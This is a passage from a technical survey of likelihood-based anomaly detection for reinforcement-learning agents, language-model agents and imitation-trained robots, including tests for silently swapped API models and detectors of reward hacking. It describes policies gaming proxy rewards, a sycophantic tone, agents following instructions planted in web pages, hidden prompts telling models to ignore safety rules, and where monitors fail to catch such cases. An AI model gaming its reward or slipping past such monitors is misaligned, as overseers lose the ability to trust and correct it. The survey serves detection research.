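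The reverse network turned out to be unnecessary, so ACTI's good results should not be credited to time reversal. A version that used only the forward likelihood, with the same calibration and smoothing, showed no significant difference in AUROC. It raised the alarm about two steps sooner and did slightly better on a measure of precision, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it over ACTI.

### How much the actions contribute

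Giving the networks the agent's action as input raised the average AUROC by only 0.010. In an earlier trial with a single policy, evaluated within episodes, the measured gain was about 0.09, which shows that the older evaluation method can greatly overstate the gain.

The small gain has a simple explanation. A transition model without actions averages over what the policy might have done:

$$q(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q(s'\mid s,a).$$

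If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the sum has one term and the action adds nothing. Knowing the action can raise the average log-likelihood of normal transitions by at most the policy's entropy. The lunar lander's policy chose at random among four engine commands 5% of the time and otherwise took its preferred action, so its entropy was about 0.20 nats. For the toy goalkeeper, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the limit is 1.04 nats. Mittag and colleagues also expect that actions might help more with a more random policy, but they did not test one.

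The average also hides large differences between faults. The AUROCs below are for faults that qualified only in some environments. Those in the states column are based on a simple distance from the usual state, scaled by its normal spread.

| Environment and fault | States | DEXTER | PEDM | ACTI without actions | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, delayed readings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
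| Acrobot, exaggerated movements | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah, readings shuffled in time | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Breakout, weaker effect of one action | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Delayed readings on the lunar lander are the clearest case for including actions. The delayed positions still form an ordinary series, so the states and their changes look normal, and only the mismatch between the engine commands and the recorded movement reveals the delay. But in Breakout, ACTI did no better with actions than without them on the fault that affects only one action.

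All these tests use the action as an input to a model of what happens next. None of the fifteen detectors measures how probable the action was, so the experiment cannot show whether an action score would have done better or worse. Adding an action score would also require changing the design, because for every common fault except the stuck actuator, the researchers altered the recorded readings after the run had ended. The policy had acted on clean readings, so its recorded actions no longer fitted the recorded states, and an action score would have detected the mismatch. With a real sensor fault, the policy receives the bad readings and responds to them, so its actions score as normal under its own probabilities. The faults also came only from sensors, machinery and physics, since the study included no opponents.

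### Distance from a clean profile

ACTI does not flag low values of i_t. It compares each value with the average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of clean episodes at the same step, and ignores the sign of the difference:

$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

A fault can raise or lower the value. A transition likelihood rises, for example, if a robot freezes and each state repeats the one before. Suppose the clean log-likelihood at a given step averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, and a frozen robot reaches 18. A test that flags only low likelihoods would treat the robot as unusually normal, even though its value is three standard deviations above the mean (z = 3). On Breakout, Mittag and colleagues compared three versions of the score using the same trained networks. Flagging high values of i_t gave an AUROC of 0.491 and flagging low values gave 0.548, both close to chance, while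 using the absolute deviation gave 0.922. The comparison used the difference between the two likelihoods, so it doesn't show how badly a one-sided test on the forward likelihood alone would do.

The profile for each step also corrects for drift. Compared with a single average for the whole episode, it increased the AUROC by 0.009 and triggered the alarm 16 steps earlier. However, it requires episodes that follow a similar timetable, so it doesn't suit a warehouse robot that works all day and has no matching steps to compare.

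Ignoring the sign makes a fault harder to detect when it shifts the value slightly but always in the same direction. Suppose i_t shifts by half a standard deviation and the steps are independent and follow a bell curve. Over 20 steps, the average signed deviation is then 2.2 standard errors from its normal value, but the average absolute deviation is only 0.7 standard errors from its normal value.

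### Smoothing and the alarm

The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps. For medium-strength faults, lengthening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. The AUROC gain of 0.040 is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores single transitions. A fairer comparison would smooth PEDM's scores the same way.

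Averaging over a long window hides brief faults. A fault that raises z by 2 for a single step is 3.3 standard deviations above normal without smoothing and 0.7 with it.

The delays also depend on a threshold that allows many false alarms. Averaged over faults of all strengths, ACTI took 11.1 steps to raise an alarm and PEDM 12.5, but Mittag and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 5% of clean steps, or 50 in a 1,000-step episode, also triggered one. An alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would go off after 20 steps on average. Real false alarms come in clusters, so the wait for one is usually longer, but some of the quick detections are probably luck. In OOD-RL-Bench, they had instead set PEDM's threshold at the highest score it gave to held-out clean data. PEDM still had the best AUROC of the eight detectors there, but it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out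 of the 334 that remained after the fault began. Missed faults were counted as 334 steps.

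## Language-model agents and robots trained by imitation

At each step, the lunar lander picked one of four engine commands. A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program. The text is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on everything before it. The log-probability of an action y with n tokens is therefore a sum:

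$$\ln q(y\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q(y_i\mid s,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The earlier results also apply to language-model agents, with tokens in place of actions. For example, if an agent follows instructions planted in a web page, its centred scores still have an expected sum of zero under its own model and sampling settings. Language-model agents add a new difficulty, because two different texts can be the same action.

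### One action, many phrasings

Suppose an assistant has to email Anna the minutes of a meeting. Under the reference model, the assistant names the recipient before the subject 98% of the time. In either order, it picks Anna 97% of the time and Anton 3%, and the other tokens are practically certain.

| Tool call | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| `send_email(to="Anna", subject="Minutes")` | −0.05 |
| `send_email(subject="Minutes", to="Anna")` | −3.94 |
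| `send_email(to="Anton", subject="Minutes")` | −3.53 |

The first two calls send the same email, but their scores differ by 3.9 nats. The third call sends the minutes to the wrong person, yet it scores as more normal than the harmless reordering.

The tester can fix this by adding up the probabilities of all phrasings of an action. Emailing Anna then has a log-probability of −0.03 and emailing Anton −3.51. This is easy with two arguments, but a free-text message has far too many phrasings to list. The tester could instead draw many responses from the model and count how many represent the same action, but 100 draws will usually contain no example of an action with probability 0.001. Someone also has to decide which texts count as the same action.

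Length causes a different problem, because averaging over many tokens can hide a short mistake, which here may be a single token. If the assistant surrounds a 12-token call with 200 tokens of explanation, choosing Anton lowers the average log-likelihood per token by only 0.016 nats. With a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, the standard error of the average is 0.069 nats, so the drop is too small to distinguish from noise.

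A wordier format also raises the raw average without making the agent any more normal, because brackets and quotation marks are nearly certain once a tool call has begun. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A model that correctly writes consecutive numbers gets a higher likelihood than one that correctly writes random numbers, because consecutive numbers are easier to predict. The centred score corrects for this, but it requires the probabilities of all possible tokens at every position.

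Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. The probability of the action is then an average over everything the agent might have thought:

$$q(y\mid s)=\sum_r q(r\mid s)\,q(y\mid s,r).$$

Once the agent has concluded in its reasoning r that Anton should get the minutes, the call to Anton is almost certain, so its log-probability given r is close to zero. Scoring the reasoning as well would include the step where the mistake happened, but it would bring back the problem of length. If the provider hides the reasoning, the tester can neither condition on it nor score it.

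Testers often cannot get the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent requests to models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered (each is one model at one provider), 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A tester can always score the text with an open model run locally, but unless the agent uses that same model, the score measures how likely the text is under a different one.

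### Detectors for agent trajectories

Two detectors from 2026 judge whole trajectories of language-model agents, and neither uses a likelihood score. The first is a verifier, a language model trained to read a trajectory and report whether something went wrong and at which step. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the verifier's training data from successful trajectories in 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. They altered one step of a trajectory and had a language model write the rest, so that the agent failed, took redundant steps, or continued when it should have stopped. The resulting dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal.

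They then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on these examples. Training maximised the log-likelihood of the correct verdict, but the detector never computes how probable the agent's actions were. Such detectors are usually evaluated by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of anomalies caught) and is 100% for a perfect detector. The trained verifier's F1, averaged over the normal and abnormal classes, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It correctly identified the faulty step in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 9.1%.

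The verifier reached an F1 of 83.1% on household tasks when they were left out of its training, almost as high as when they were included. But in every domain, a language model had written the altered trajectories from the faulty step onwards, so the verifier may partly have learned to recognise a change of author. Liu and colleagues had people check 500 examples, which confirmed that the labels were mostly right but doesn't rule out this possibility.

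The second detector, from *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), is a much smaller network trained only on normal trajectories. It turns each step into a list of numbers, compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and reconstructs the steps from them. A large reconstruction error suggests a malformed plan. Contrastive training also places each task close to its own trajectory and far from those of other tasks, so the network can flag a sensible plan for the wrong task.

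The reconstruction error measures how accurately the network can rebuild a sequence after compressing it. The network has already received the step that it is rebuilding, so the error does not measure how predictable each action was from what came before it, as a likelihood score does.

On two balanced synthetic sets, Trajectory Guard had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94, and 0.92 combined. On a validation set, the contrastive part alone scored 0.82 and the reconstruction part alone scored 0.75. Gemini Flash 1.5, a general language model used as a judge, did slightly better on the synthetic sets, with 0.95, but took about 600 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard. A simpler detector that averaged all the steps of a trajectory scored only 0.69. Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes the abnormal steps, as it does with tokens.

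Advani also tested the network on two outside collections of real failures, where its recall was 0.86 and 0.92. These collections contain no normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. Judging from its precision and recall on the synthetic sets, the network wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal trajectories in them. Trajectory length may also have helped it detect the synthetic anomalies, because GPT-5 created them by inserting one to three extra steps, and the network's reconstruction error tends to rise in long trajectories even when they are valid.

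Neither study tested token probability or perplexity as a baseline, so their results don't show whether a likelihood score would have done better or worse. A likelihood score might miss an agent stuck in a loop, because language models tend to give repeated text a high probability and each repetition could make the agent look more normal. On altered trajectories like those in TrajAD, a likelihood score might do well only because it detects that another model wrote the second half.

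### Has somebody swapped the model?

Likelihood is much better suited to checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises. A policy's own probabilities are informative when the actions may come from something else, and here they may not come from the advertised model. Any difference from the advertised model counts as a change, so nobody has to decide which texts amount to the same action.

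Providers have reasons to change a model without announcing it. For example, quantization saves money by storing the network's parameters with fewer bits, but it can lower quality. Bugs can also change a model's output. Karvonen and colleagues cite one at Anthropic in 2025 that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled and, for weeks, caused errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

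The simplest check is to run a trusted copy of the model and compute the average surprise (negative log-likelihood) of the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that also uses the provider's random seed to compute which token the provider should have drawn. When nothing is wrong, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. They generated about a million tokens for each of nine configurations of three open models. To detect some changes, such as quantization, the likelihood score needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as the stricter test.

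In one setting, the likelihood score detected a change that the standard version of the seed test missed. Karvonen and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, from 1.0 to 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with normal data from several types of hardware. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more common, which directly raises the average surprise that the likelihood score measures. With the three-action reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the same temperature change raises average surprise by 0.047 nats, and a tester needs about 2,000 draws for that to reach three standard errors.

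*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that accounts for differences in how predictable the answers to each prompt are. For each prompt, the test scores one response from the provider and 100 from the trusted copy, then finds the rank of the provider's response. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, whether the prompt asks for consecutive numbers or random ones. The test flags any uneven pattern of ranks, so it can also catch responses that are too predictable.

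Of the five scores compared for the ranking, log-rank was the most sensitive, ahead of plain log-likelihood and entropy. It replaces each token's probability with the token's position in the model's list of likely tokens, then averages the logarithms of those positions.

The test detected hidden system prompts that instructed the model to ignore its safety rules. The model's parameters had not changed, but its input differed from that of the trusted copy, which had not received the hidden text. Quantization to 8 bits was much harder to detect. For two of the three models tested, the detection rate averaged about 5%, no better than the test's allowed false-alarm rate.

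### Comparing texts and tracking probabilities

A tester without any probabilities can still compare samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect responses to the same prompts from the provider and from the original model. They count the positions at which two responses have the same token, and check whether responses from the same source agree more often than responses from different sources. For one prompt, the quantity they estimate works out as

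$$D=\sum_i\sum_v\big(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\big)^2,$$

where P_i(v) and Q_i(v) are the probabilities that the original and the provider's model write token v at position i. This is not a likelihood score, and it misses changes that affect only which tokens occur together. To set the threshold, they simulate how large the estimate of D gets when both samples come from the original.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical signature to the text). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Some differed from the original about as much as a different language model would.

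This test compares text, so it is sensitive to formatting. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to one provider's Mistral model, it detected a difference every time. The provider had left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the detection rate to 21%.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compare the model's token probabilities instead of its text. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values fluctuate even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process requests in batches and the rounding depends on the batch. To allow for this, they average each candidate's log-probability over ten requests and compare the averages with those from an earlier ten. They then shuffle the 20 requests between the two sets many times to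 see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

A later method needs only the tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost tied. At temperature T, if one token leads the other by δ in the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, the model picks it with probability

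$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, each has a 50% probability. If a small change to the model gives one of them a lead of 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few samples are enough. An ordinary prompt with one clear favourite would be useless at such a low temperature, because the model would give the same token before and after the change.

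| Test | What the tester needs | Output checked in each test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed test (Karvonen and colleagues) | Original model and random seed | 300 tokens | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit quantization |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Original model | 100 responses of up to 30 tokens | Average power of 39–64% for 4-bit quantization |
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | Responses from the original | About 250 responses of up to 50 tokens | Median power of 77% |
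| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Log-probabilities | 10 tokens | AUROC of 0.915 for small changes |
| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Tokens only | 15 tokens | AUROC of 0.90 for small changes |

The results use different measures and test different changes, so they can't be ranked against each other. The rank test's power is an average over cases in which the share of responses from the altered model ranged from none to all. Direct comparisons do favour tracking probabilities. On the same 290 altered models, including some with a single step of extra training, probability tracking had an AUROC of 0.915 and the text comparison had 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with probability tracking and $146 with the text comparison.

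Such low costs make it possible to monitor many endpoints. Probability tracking ran on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. The tied-token method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of them matches a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The other changes have no direct confirmation.

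A detected change does not necessarily make the model worse. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial update to the software that splits text into tokens. Benchmark scores measure quality more directly, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that if a provider does not disclose its temperature, a poor score could come from a higher temperature or from a different model.

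### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robots trained by imitation learn to copy recorded human demonstrations, so there may be no reward to show that something has gone wrong. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. At each decision, the robot receives camera images and joint readings and plans a short sequence of movements. FAIL-Detect turns this information into one number and raises an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold.

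Their best score, logpZO, uses a normalizing flow fitted to observations and ignores the robot's actions. The flow turns each observation into a list of numbers Z, and the score is the sum of their squares. The full likelihood of the observation would also include the correction for stretching, but logpZO leaves it out because it is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Ignoring actions is sensible for this task because a robot that has dropped its tool still draws its next movement from its own policy.

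FAIL-Detect flags only high scores, so like any one-sided test it can miss observations that are too probable. If Z has 100 entries, familiar observations score about 100 on average, but an observation that the flow maps to the exact centre of the bell curve scores zero, so it isn't flagged.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction and changes during the run. In a simplified version, the tester takes 99 successful runs and records the largest amount by which each one exceeded the usual score for that moment. The 95th smallest of these amounts becomes the margin added to the usual score. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it ever crosses the threshold and raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

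Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, with 2,000 runs per task. In half of the tests, they raised the camera 10 centimetres during the run. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill, with 50 runs per task. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator would have to choose a score before knowing which one works best.

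No score was best in every comparison, but logpZO was in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. STAC, an older method that uses only actions, was in the top three in 9. At every step, STAC generates 256 possible plans and measures how much they disagree with the plans from the step before. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. The nine scores did not include the plain log-likelihood of an action given the observation.

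Unfamiliar conditions caused many false alarms on the real robot. When the towel started crumpled or had a new colour, most scores flagged too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. Setting the threshold from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but the operator then has to collect such runs for each new situation. Xu and colleagues observe that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. That would change the detector's purpose, because the robot did fold the towel in those runs.

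FAIL-Detect's tests did not cover vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. One of these, OpenVLA, writes each movement as a few tokens, with 256 possible values for each direction of motion, so the probability of an action can be calculated exactly. But neighbouring values produce almost the same movement. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten neighbouring values, each has a log-probability of −2.30, even though the robot's motion is practically certain. As with the two emails to Anna, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of equivalent actions before treating a low score as evidence of an unusual movement.

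## Whether unusual behaviour is manipulated or degraded behaviour

A tester who treats a low likelihood score as a warning relies on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. Manipulating an agent changes the situations it meets.
2. Changed situations change its actions.
3. Changed actions lower its score.
4. A low score indicates harm.

The first three lead from cause to symptom, but the tester has to reason from symptom to cause. Even if all three always held, a low score could come from a worn motor or a poorly fitted reference. Manipulation and harm can also occur separately. Somebody may attack an agent without success, and an agent may fail at its task because its training rewarded the wrong thing.

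### From manipulation to a low score

Tampering with an agent's network is a counterexample to the first premise. If somebody alters the goalkeeper's parameters so that it always dives left, the next kicker still shoots as before. The argument does not need the premise here, because tampering changes the agent's actions directly.

If an opponent acts only through the environment and a frozen keeper starts conceding more goals for reasons other than chance, something in the states or transitions must have changed. The change can be just in how often familiar shots occur. Suppose the keeper saves 90% of shots to its left and 60% of shots to its right, and normal kickers use both sides equally. A kicker who always shoots right lowers the save rate from 75% to 60% using only shots that normal kickers also take.

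The second premise fails when the policy doesn't respond to what has changed. If a kicker kicks a heavier ball along an ordinary path, a keeper that receives only the ball's position makes its usual one-handed dive, and the ball pushes its hand aside. The lack of a response is arguably suspicious if a keeper that also received the ball's weight would have used both hands. A reference model that includes weight would give the one-handed dive a low probability, but somebody has to know in advance that weight matters.

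The third premise is false for a frozen policy scored against its own probabilities. It is also false for an agent that becomes more predictable, much as unfamiliar pictures can get higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Testing for both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods, against a reference other than the current policy, largely fixes these problems. It works less well for changes that are tiny at each step and matter only because they add up.

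### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Reward hacking means gaining the stated reward while failing the intended goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The stated reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

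In one simulation, cars merge onto a motorway, and the proxy is average speed. When cars are driven as humans drive them, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. A policy trained only to maximise average speed stopped its car permanently on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging cars, but everyone behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

That car's behaviour is plainly odd, but the problem is subtler in another simulation, where an agent gives insulin to a diabetes patient and the proxy puts weight on the cost of the insulin. One policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so their action distributions were close, but the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

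A toy example shows how this can happen. Every second, a robot lawnmower takes a sideways step drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. An altered policy has the same spread but drifts left by an average of 0.1 centimetres per step, a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the normal mower is on average where it started and the altered one is a metre to the left, each with a standard deviation of 32 centimetres. If a flower bed begins 80 centimetres to the left, the normal mower has a 0.6% chance of being in it at that point, and the altered mower has a 74% chance.

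The altered mower's average centred score is −0.005, with a standard error of 0.022, so the score does not detect the alteration. The actions contain evidence of it, since the average step is more than three standard errors from zero. The centred score does not reflect this because it depends on the squared distance from the mean, which discards direction. The mower's position preserves direction, and after 1,000 steps the position's KL divergence from normal is 5 nats, exactly the sum of the divergences of the steps. As long as the environment is unchanged, the states can't diverge by more than the actions do in total, but they may combine the evidence in a more useful form.

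Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee that a policy does at least as well as the base policy. Their proof relies on a state that the agent cannot leave. Suppose that at each step an agent in a good state has a 1% chance of moving to a permanent bad one, and the episode has a 1% chance of ending. The agent spends about half its time in the bad state. If its chance of moving is 2% instead, it spends about two thirds of its time there, although the KL divergence in the good state is only 0.004 nats per step. Dividing all these probabilities by ten reduces the divergence to 0.0004 nats and leaves the shares of time almost unchanged.

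A limit on occupancy, the distribution of visited state-action pairs, does give a guarantee. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is r, and the new policy visits no pair that the base policy never visits, then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

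χ² is another measure of divergence. It divides the new policy's occupancy of each pair by the base policy's, averages this ratio over the pairs the new policy visits, and subtracts 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies on flawed proxy rewards, penalizing one kind of divergence or the other. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with both penalties measured by χ² divergence.

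| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy. For insulin, the action penalty at best did about as well as the base policy, while the occupancy penalty came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. In traffic, the two penalties did about equally well. The penalty results all use the strength that worked best, which an engineer couldn't have identified without access to the true reward. The experiments also don't show what share of hacked policies a detector would miss, because they tested penalties, and training with a penalty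 pushes a policy towards behaviour the penalty doesn't discourage.

For chatbots, the KL divergences of actions and occupancy are equal, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language-model agents that use tools. Even for plain text, a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little effect on its overall KL divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

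Divergence also doesn't measure the consequences of actions. If an insulin pump gives a fatal dose once in 10,000 decisions instead of once in a million, deaths rise a hundredfold, but the KL divergence is only 0.0004 nats per decision. *BRAC+* (2021) proves more generally that two policies' expected results can differ by any amount even when their KL divergence is small.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

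Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tried to detect reward hacking from action distributions. They had found that larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. In a traffic-merging task, small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car. In their detection task, Polynomaly, a detector is given a trusted policy with acceptable but not maximal performance and must identify which other policies are problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases.

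Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compute both policies' action distributions in the state it has reached. They used two distances. With M = (P + Q)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

and the Hellinger distance, as they define it, is ½Σ(√P − √Q)². For the toy goalkeeper with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and its altered version with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they are 0.10 and 0.11. Unlike the KL divergence, both stay finite when one policy never takes an action that the other does. The anomaly score is either the mean distance over the run or the range, the gap between the largest and smallest distance.

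| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
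| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Each detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task. The figures are also imprecise. In the first row, 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies form only 21 pairs. The detector ordered 17 of them correctly, which gives 0.810, and one more or one fewer would change the AUROC by nearly 0.05.

The range did much better than the mean on COVID, perhaps because the hacking policy differed mainly in imposing restrictions earlier, and averaging dilutes a few unusual decisions. The poor result when speed replaced journey time is more surprising, since a car that stops permanently is obviously unusual. The trusted network in that task had a single hidden layer of four units, so the acceptable policies probably also differed from it considerably.

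Later work mostly no longer relies on distance from a trusted policy alone. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combines detectors for particular kinds of hacking and reports an F1 score of 80.0%, which is 10.4 to 14.7 percentage points higher than general anomaly detectors. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) looks for outliers, as Pan and colleagues did, but uses language models to find them in groups of coding trajectories. In *RH-Detect* (2026), the best language-model judges reached an AUROC of 0.96. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.817 and flagged 35% of harmless cases at the common threshold. *RH-Detect* also notes that pooling data sources can inflate the score of a detector that only separates easy positives in one source from easy negatives in another.

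*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports the highest figure, an AUROC of 0.997 on 553 responses, for a monitor that uses a model's internal representations. That monitor was trained with supervision to recognise reward hacking, and the language-model judges use a general understanding of the task. Neither tests only whether behaviour is unusual, so these results don't support inferring harm from a low likelihood score.

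### Unusual but good behaviour

The fourth premise has the most counterexamples. Random opponents made the simulated robots' activations look abnormal but still almost always lost. If an agent keeps learning and the learning works, its results improve as its behaviour moves away from any reference fitted to its earlier play. When the robot-dog attacker began bouncing the ball off the wall, a model of its earlier play would presumably have given the shot a low probability, whether or not it went in.

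Pan and colleagues found both good and bad forms of unusual behaviour in one experiment. In the video game Riverraid, a plane normally earns points by shooting enemies. They rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks typically shot less, steered better and survived much longer, which earned points for passing checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The game score would distinguish these two kinds of agent, but the rate of shooting alone would not, because both shot unusually little.

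Skilled actions look abnormal when the reference model is fitted to weak players, as when a chess engine's moves are scored against a model of amateurs. A reference model can also be unreliable because it was fitted to too little data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes models that become overconfident in states far from the demonstrations they were fitted to. Even a sensible action can get a very low score in those states.

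A likelihood score can also be falsely reassuring. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that a careful imitation of a trusted policy must give some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take, because the imitator doesn't know enough to rule them out. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitation while straying far from the trusted policy.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether distance from a safe policy can separate hacking from real improvement. The test subtracted λ times the distance from each policy's observed reward and looked for a λ that ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and a hacking one. Suppose the safe policy earns 0, the improved one earns 10 at a distance of 2, and the hacking one earns 30 at a distance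 of 3. The improved policy ranks above the safe one only if λ is below 5, and above the hacking one only if λ is above 20, so no λ ranks it above both.

The experiments used four small grid worlds, two distances and two ways of making the policies random, with ten training runs for each combination. In 9 of the 16 combinations, no run had a suitable λ. These included every combination for the world where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable. Keeping the safe policy doesn't solve the problem either, since it did much worse in the simulated robot tasks than policies that went on learning.

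The paper's own method predicts what the agent would do after learning from a new experience, and rejects the experience if the result would be worse under the agent's current estimate of reward. Because it compares expected results, it separated cases that distance could not. It performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks. However, it needs initial data free of hacking, and it can't reject a hack that its reward estimate already rates highly.

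The fourth premise is most defensible in a weaker form. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation with the proxy reward. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for state-action pairs the reference policy never reaches, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Past good results therefore provide almost no assurance about state-action pairs that are very improbable in normal play. That is a reason to check what the agent is achieving, but it doesn't make harm likely.

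### Measuring results separately

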